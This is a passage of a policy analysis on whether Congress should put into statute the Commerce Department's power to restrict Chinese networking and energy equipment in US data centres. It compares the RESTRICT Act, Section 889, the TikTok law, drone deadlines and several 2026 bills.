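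The bill never got a committee vote. It was so broad that it drew opposition from people who rarely agree. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to its vague terms and limited court review, while conservative commentators called it a licence for government control of the internet. Because the bill allowed prison sentences of up to 20 years, many people feared that someone could be jailed for using a VPN to reach a banned app. Warner's office said the bill was aimed at companies, not ordinary users, but critics replied that the text didn't clearly rule out prosecuting users.

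Most of the objections to the RESTRICT Act were about speech, and a bill limited to data-centre hardware would avoid them. Scott and Hagerty instead chose a broad bill with exceptions. Their bill improves on the RESTRICT Act, but it has similar prison terms and provisions for secret evidence.

### Huawei and TikTok

Congress has had more success when it names the target. In Section 889 of the defence act for fiscal year 2019, it barred federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies. A year after that ban took effect, a second one stopped agencies from contracting with companies that used the equipment. In 2019, the White House budget office asked for more time on the second ban, but Congress did not give it, and both bans took effect on the dates in the law.

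Section 889's dates are a useful model, but its definitions would suit a sabotage law poorly. It exempts telecoms equipment that cannot redirect users' traffic or reveal its contents. A transceiver would have a good claim to that exemption because it only passes encrypted signals along. The exemption makes sense in a law against spying, but in a law against sabotage it would let through parts that can be made to fail on command.

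The TikTok law shows that Congress can act quickly, but also that a law may achieve little if the president doesn't enforce it. House members introduced the bill in early March 2024, and President Biden signed a version of it on 24 April. The law named TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, and gave them 270 days to separate before app stores and hosting companies had to drop the app. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025, two days before the deadline. On 20 January President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. He extended that instruction repeatedly until a deal for TikTok's American business closed a year later.

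The approach that had failed in 2020 under IEEPA won easily in court once Congress wrote it into statute. A president who wanted a deal then did not apply the statute.

### The bills that name equipment

Several bills from 2026 follow this more direct approach. On 25 September, four senators from both parties introduced the one closest to the transceiver dispute, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *Senate Bill Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers* explains that the bill names Innolight and Eoptolink, along with their affiliates, and lets the secretaries of war and commerce add other companies. It would also cover devices that contain these companies' firmware, which is the right test for sabotage.

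The ban would apply only to the government's national security systems and would start after a five-year transition. If Congress passed it in January 2027, agencies could keep buying Chinese modules until January 2032 and could then seek renewable waivers if no trusted supplier existed. The delay would give Coherent and others time to build factories, but five years is a long time to leave the danger in place if it is as serious as the sponsors say.

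Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, proposed a much blunter restriction for military land. His amendment to the House defence bill would stop the Pentagon from leasing land for a private data centre unless the company agreed not to use data-centre equipment with components made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. An unnamed Army official objected that this would drive companies away from secure federal sites, according to Federal News Network's *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (2026).

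The Army has a point, and the amendment also uses the wrong test, because it depends on where a component was made rather than who controls the firmware. An American company's server could fail the test because it contains a fan from Shenzhen, while a module that China's Innolight assembled in Thailand from parts made outside China could pass.

The most advanced of these bills is about cars. On 22 July the Senate Commerce Committee approved a measure by Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, that he says would prevent a "massive national security threat" (Roll Call, *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel*, 2026). Truck News' *Senate panel OKs bill banning some foreign vehicle technologies* reports that the bill would turn Commerce's approach to connected vehicles into a permanent ban and extend it, for example by keeping out carmakers with more than 15% Chinese ownership.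 The House had not yet considered its own version.

Even the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, thinks the connected-vehicle bill will need substantial changes before it can become law, according to *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026). A data-centre bill would probably face the same difficulty, because a fixed ownership limit or parts list is easy to attack as too broad. A fixed limit or list is also hard to correct later.

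The most sensible list so far of products to restrict in data centres may come from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In its 2024 annual report, the commission asked Congress to consider restricting Chinese-controlled energy products that involve remote servicing or monitoring, such as backup batteries for industrial sites and transformers with their associated equipment. Because the definition includes remote access, it covers the inverters and battery systems that are easiest to disable from outside and leaves out simple metal parts.

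### The case for codifying

The best argument for a statute is legal, but it is narrower than supporters suggest. A ban on new transceivers would probably survive in court under IEEPA anyway, so a statute would add little for anyone who mainly wants to stop new imports. It would help most in defending orders to stop using equipment that the owner has fully paid for, and restrictions on Chinese cloud services that carry people's speech. It would also remove the risk that the power lapses because one May a president does not sign the notice renewing the emergency.

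Supporters also hope that a statute would protect the programme from trade bargaining. It would help a little, because China could no longer ask a president to end the whole programme by letting the emergency lapse. But China usually asks only for no new restrictions, and an administration can agree to that whatever law the power rests on.

The argument about money and staff is weaker still. Neither Senate bill provides any money for the office. Congress can fund an office that rests on an executive order, and establishing one by statute doesn't guarantee it adequate funding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*, the ICTS office asked for another $3.3 million and seven posts in the 2025 budget just to prepare rules on foreign customers who train AI models on American cloud services. Reviewing the contents of data centres would surely need more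 people than that. Slotkin's hiring provision would help, but less than an appropriation would.

The Scott and Hagerty draft would not give companies clearer rules. It leaves "undue" and "unacceptable" undefined. It keeps the phrase "primarily intended", so a lawyer still couldn't say for certain whether a cooling controller is ICTS. The draft lets Commerce license transactions that a class rule would otherwise forbid, but the executive order already allows that.

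Licensing everyone who wanted reassurance would be unworkable. Lawfare's *Using a Sanctions Framework to Fix the ICTS Executive Order* warned in 2021 that, with so many firms affected, applications would overwhelm the department and occupy staff who should be looking for real threats. It proposed a published list of barred suppliers instead, which Commerce could create without Congress.

Oversight is a more convincing reason. The draft would require the office to give Congress any information it obtained in its work if the chairman or the senior minority member of the relevant committee asked for it. The minority member's right to ask matters because a president's own party may prefer not to. The office would also have to report every year on what it had done, and it would find a report with nothing about China awkward to defend.

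Congress can already do some of this without a new law, though in one case that took a determined chairman and a public scandal. In late 2026 Scott threatened to subpoena Commerce Secretary Lutnick over the department's approval of chip sales to China, and about an hour later the White House confirmed that Lutnick would testify, according to IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick*.

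### The case against

Opponents can fairly say that a power over every foreign-exposed device in the country is too large to make permanent. Phones and home routers are ICTS, and under the draft Commerce could ban their use as well as their sale. Scott and Hagerty address this with a five-year limit, after which Congress would have to decide again. That is a better safeguard than the yearly renewal of the emergency, which a president can do with one short notice. But it gives little certainty to a company planning a site to last fifteen years.

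The exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act deserves more criticism than the draft's length. In its summary of the draft, the Senate Banking Committee explains that Commerce's decisions would not be subject to the usual rules on public comment and court review, as its export controls already are not. A company could still go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 180 days and argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute or breached the Constitution. But it could no longer argue that Commerce had reasoned badly or ignored milder measures, which would be its most promising argument against a transceiver rule.

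Supporters would call the exemption a strength because it makes a rule harder to block. But public comment is valuable for hardware rules, as it was when Commerce narrowed the car rule. The government's fear of revealing secrets doesn't justify the exemption either, since the draft deals with secret evidence separately.

The draft bill may go too far in withholding evidence from the company. It would keep back even some unclassified material, including certain law-enforcement records, which is hard to reconcile with *Ralls*. The bill is meant to remove legal weaknesses, but this provision could create a new one because a statute can't override the constitution's guarantee of due process.

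The objection that a statute would reduce flexibility is harder to judge. If Congress limits the list of adversaries to five countries, Commerce can't react quickly to a sixth, although Congress could add one. A list of components would become outdated sooner, and a law about pluggable transceivers might not cover whatever replaces them in 2032. Congress can avoid this by defining parts by their function, such as allowing a supplier to change their code after the sale, and leaving Commerce to maintain the list of products.

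A Commerce finding under Executive Order 13873 can trigger an entry on the FCC's Covered List, but the draft doesn't give findings under the new act the same effect. If Commerce relied only on the act, a manufacturer could argue that the finding couldn't trigger an entry. Commerce could avoid this by citing both the order and the act, and Congress could fix it by adding one sentence.

A separate House bill, proposed in September 2026 by Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, would limit the FCC's new technology listings to products from companies that a foreign adversary controls. Financial Express' *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) reports that the FCC would also have to give Congress seven days' notice, and that Commerce would have to provide input before certain decisions. The limit on listings would spare German inverters and Japanese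 transceivers. But requiring Commerce's input could give more influence over the FCC's work to a department that stopped its own China rules to protect a truce.

The last objection is that no statute can make an unwilling administration act. The shelving of the data-centre rule is the obvious test.

### Would codification have stopped the shelving?

In early 2026 Commerce had an office, a legal power it had used against two other kinds of technology, and apparently a nearly finished rule. The only obstacle was its unwillingness to issue the rule while Trump was protecting his truce with Xi.

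Establishing the office in law would not have changed this. The office already existed when its staff were told to concentrate on Iran and Russia. Under Slotkin's bill, the secretary would still choose the office's head and could presumably replace that person, as Commerce did in January 2026. The assistant secretary proposed by Scott and Hagerty would have more standing after a Senate vote, but would report to the under secretary for industry and security. In 2025 that under secretary was Jeffrey Kessler, whom Reuters' sources blamed for the early delays.

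A standing power would not have helped either, because the emergency was in force throughout and doubt about the law was not among the reported reasons for the delay. *Trump Admin Prepares Massive Ban On Chinese Data Center Tech* (Leong, 2026) still named Commerce in August as one of two agencies that might issue new restrictions.

Export controls are a good comparison because Commerce has had a permanent statute for them since 2018. IBTimes UK reports that the department approved the sale of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, and that the administration chose not to add dozens of Chinese companies to the Entity List. The statute left the administration free to make those decisions.

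Limits on discretion could have made some difference if they had applied to decisions not to act. A narrower definition of "undue risk" restrains only a secretary who wants to act. A requirement to explain a decision not to act would have been more useful, because Commerce would have had to tell Congress why it was dropping a rule it had spent more than a year preparing. Scott and Hagerty's information clause does not require such an explanation. It covers information that the office obtains, such as a supplier's answers to a subpoena, but probably not an instruction from the department's own leaders.

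Only an order from Congress to restrict the equipment would have had a good chance of preventing the shelving, and even then much would have depended on the wording.

### A duty with a deadline

Two drone measures come close to a natural experiment on this point. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress gave the national security agencies one year to decide whether drones from the Chinese companies DJI and Autel posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency decided in time, the FCC had to add those companies' equipment to the Covered List. The deadline was 23 December 2025, less than two months after the truce. On 22 December the FCC listed foreign-made drones, including the equipment Congress had named. A few weeks later Commerce withdrew its own drone rule, which had no deadline.

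The two measures concerned the same products and the same Chinese companies during the same truce, but only the one with a deadline and a default went ahead. The other depended on Commerce's discretion. This is the strongest evidence that wording matters, though it is only one case. The FCC later listed routers and inverters without such a deadline, so it might have listed drones without one too.

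Suppose Congress had passed a law in January 2025 on Chinese networking equipment in data centres, with one year to act. The administration's choices in early 2026 would have depended on the wording:

| Wording | What the administration could have done |
|---|---|
| Commerce may restrict the equipment | Shelve the rule and say nothing, as it did |
| Commerce must decide by a date | Miss the date, or publish a finding that the risk is acceptable |
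| Commerce must decide by a date, or a restriction begins | Publish that finding, use any waiver in the law, or let the restriction begin |
| The law itself bans the equipment from a date | Use any waiver, or openly refuse to enforce the law |

A deadline alone wouldn't guarantee a decision, because agencies often miss deadlines and someone then has to sue. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can order an agency to make a decision that the law requires, though it can't dictate the answer. The Scott and Hagerty draft would stop the whole act from applying, including that part. If the senators only added a deadline, it might be impossible to enforce, so they would also need to restore the right to sue or specify what happens if Commerce does nothing.

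A default deals with the usual kind of shelving, which happens without an announcement. The secretary could still publish a finding that Chinese switches and transceivers are safe enough, but he would have to sign it, and any earlier draft from his department that concluded the opposite would become embarrassing.

No wording can fully prevent a president from declining to enforce a ban, as Trump did with TikTok, and companies may believe his promise that nobody will punish them. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for almost a month after Trump's first order, until the Justice Department reassured them, while Oracle went on hosting the app. A hyperscaler choosing equipment it will use for many years would have reason to be cautious, because a later president might enforce the law. An unenforced ban would therefore still discourage some purchases, though not reliably.

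Supporters of a default should also consider its drawbacks. A restriction could begin because two officials couldn't agree, before anyone had checked whether Coherent could supply enough modules. A president negotiating over rare earths would also have one less concession to offer. That may strengthen his position, since he could truthfully tell Beijing that the decision isn't his, but it may equally lead Beijing to retaliate, as it did after the FCC's drone ban.

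The sensible response is to make the default mild enough that triggering it by accident would do little harm. If Commerce missed its deadline, operators might have to report which Chinese equipment they run and take sole control of its updates, but a ban on buying more would still require a decision. For inverters and battery systems with a live connection to their makers, the default could also require cutting that connection. This default would cost far less than a sudden ban on transceivers, and it would begin to produce an inventory of installed equipment, which nobody in Washington has.
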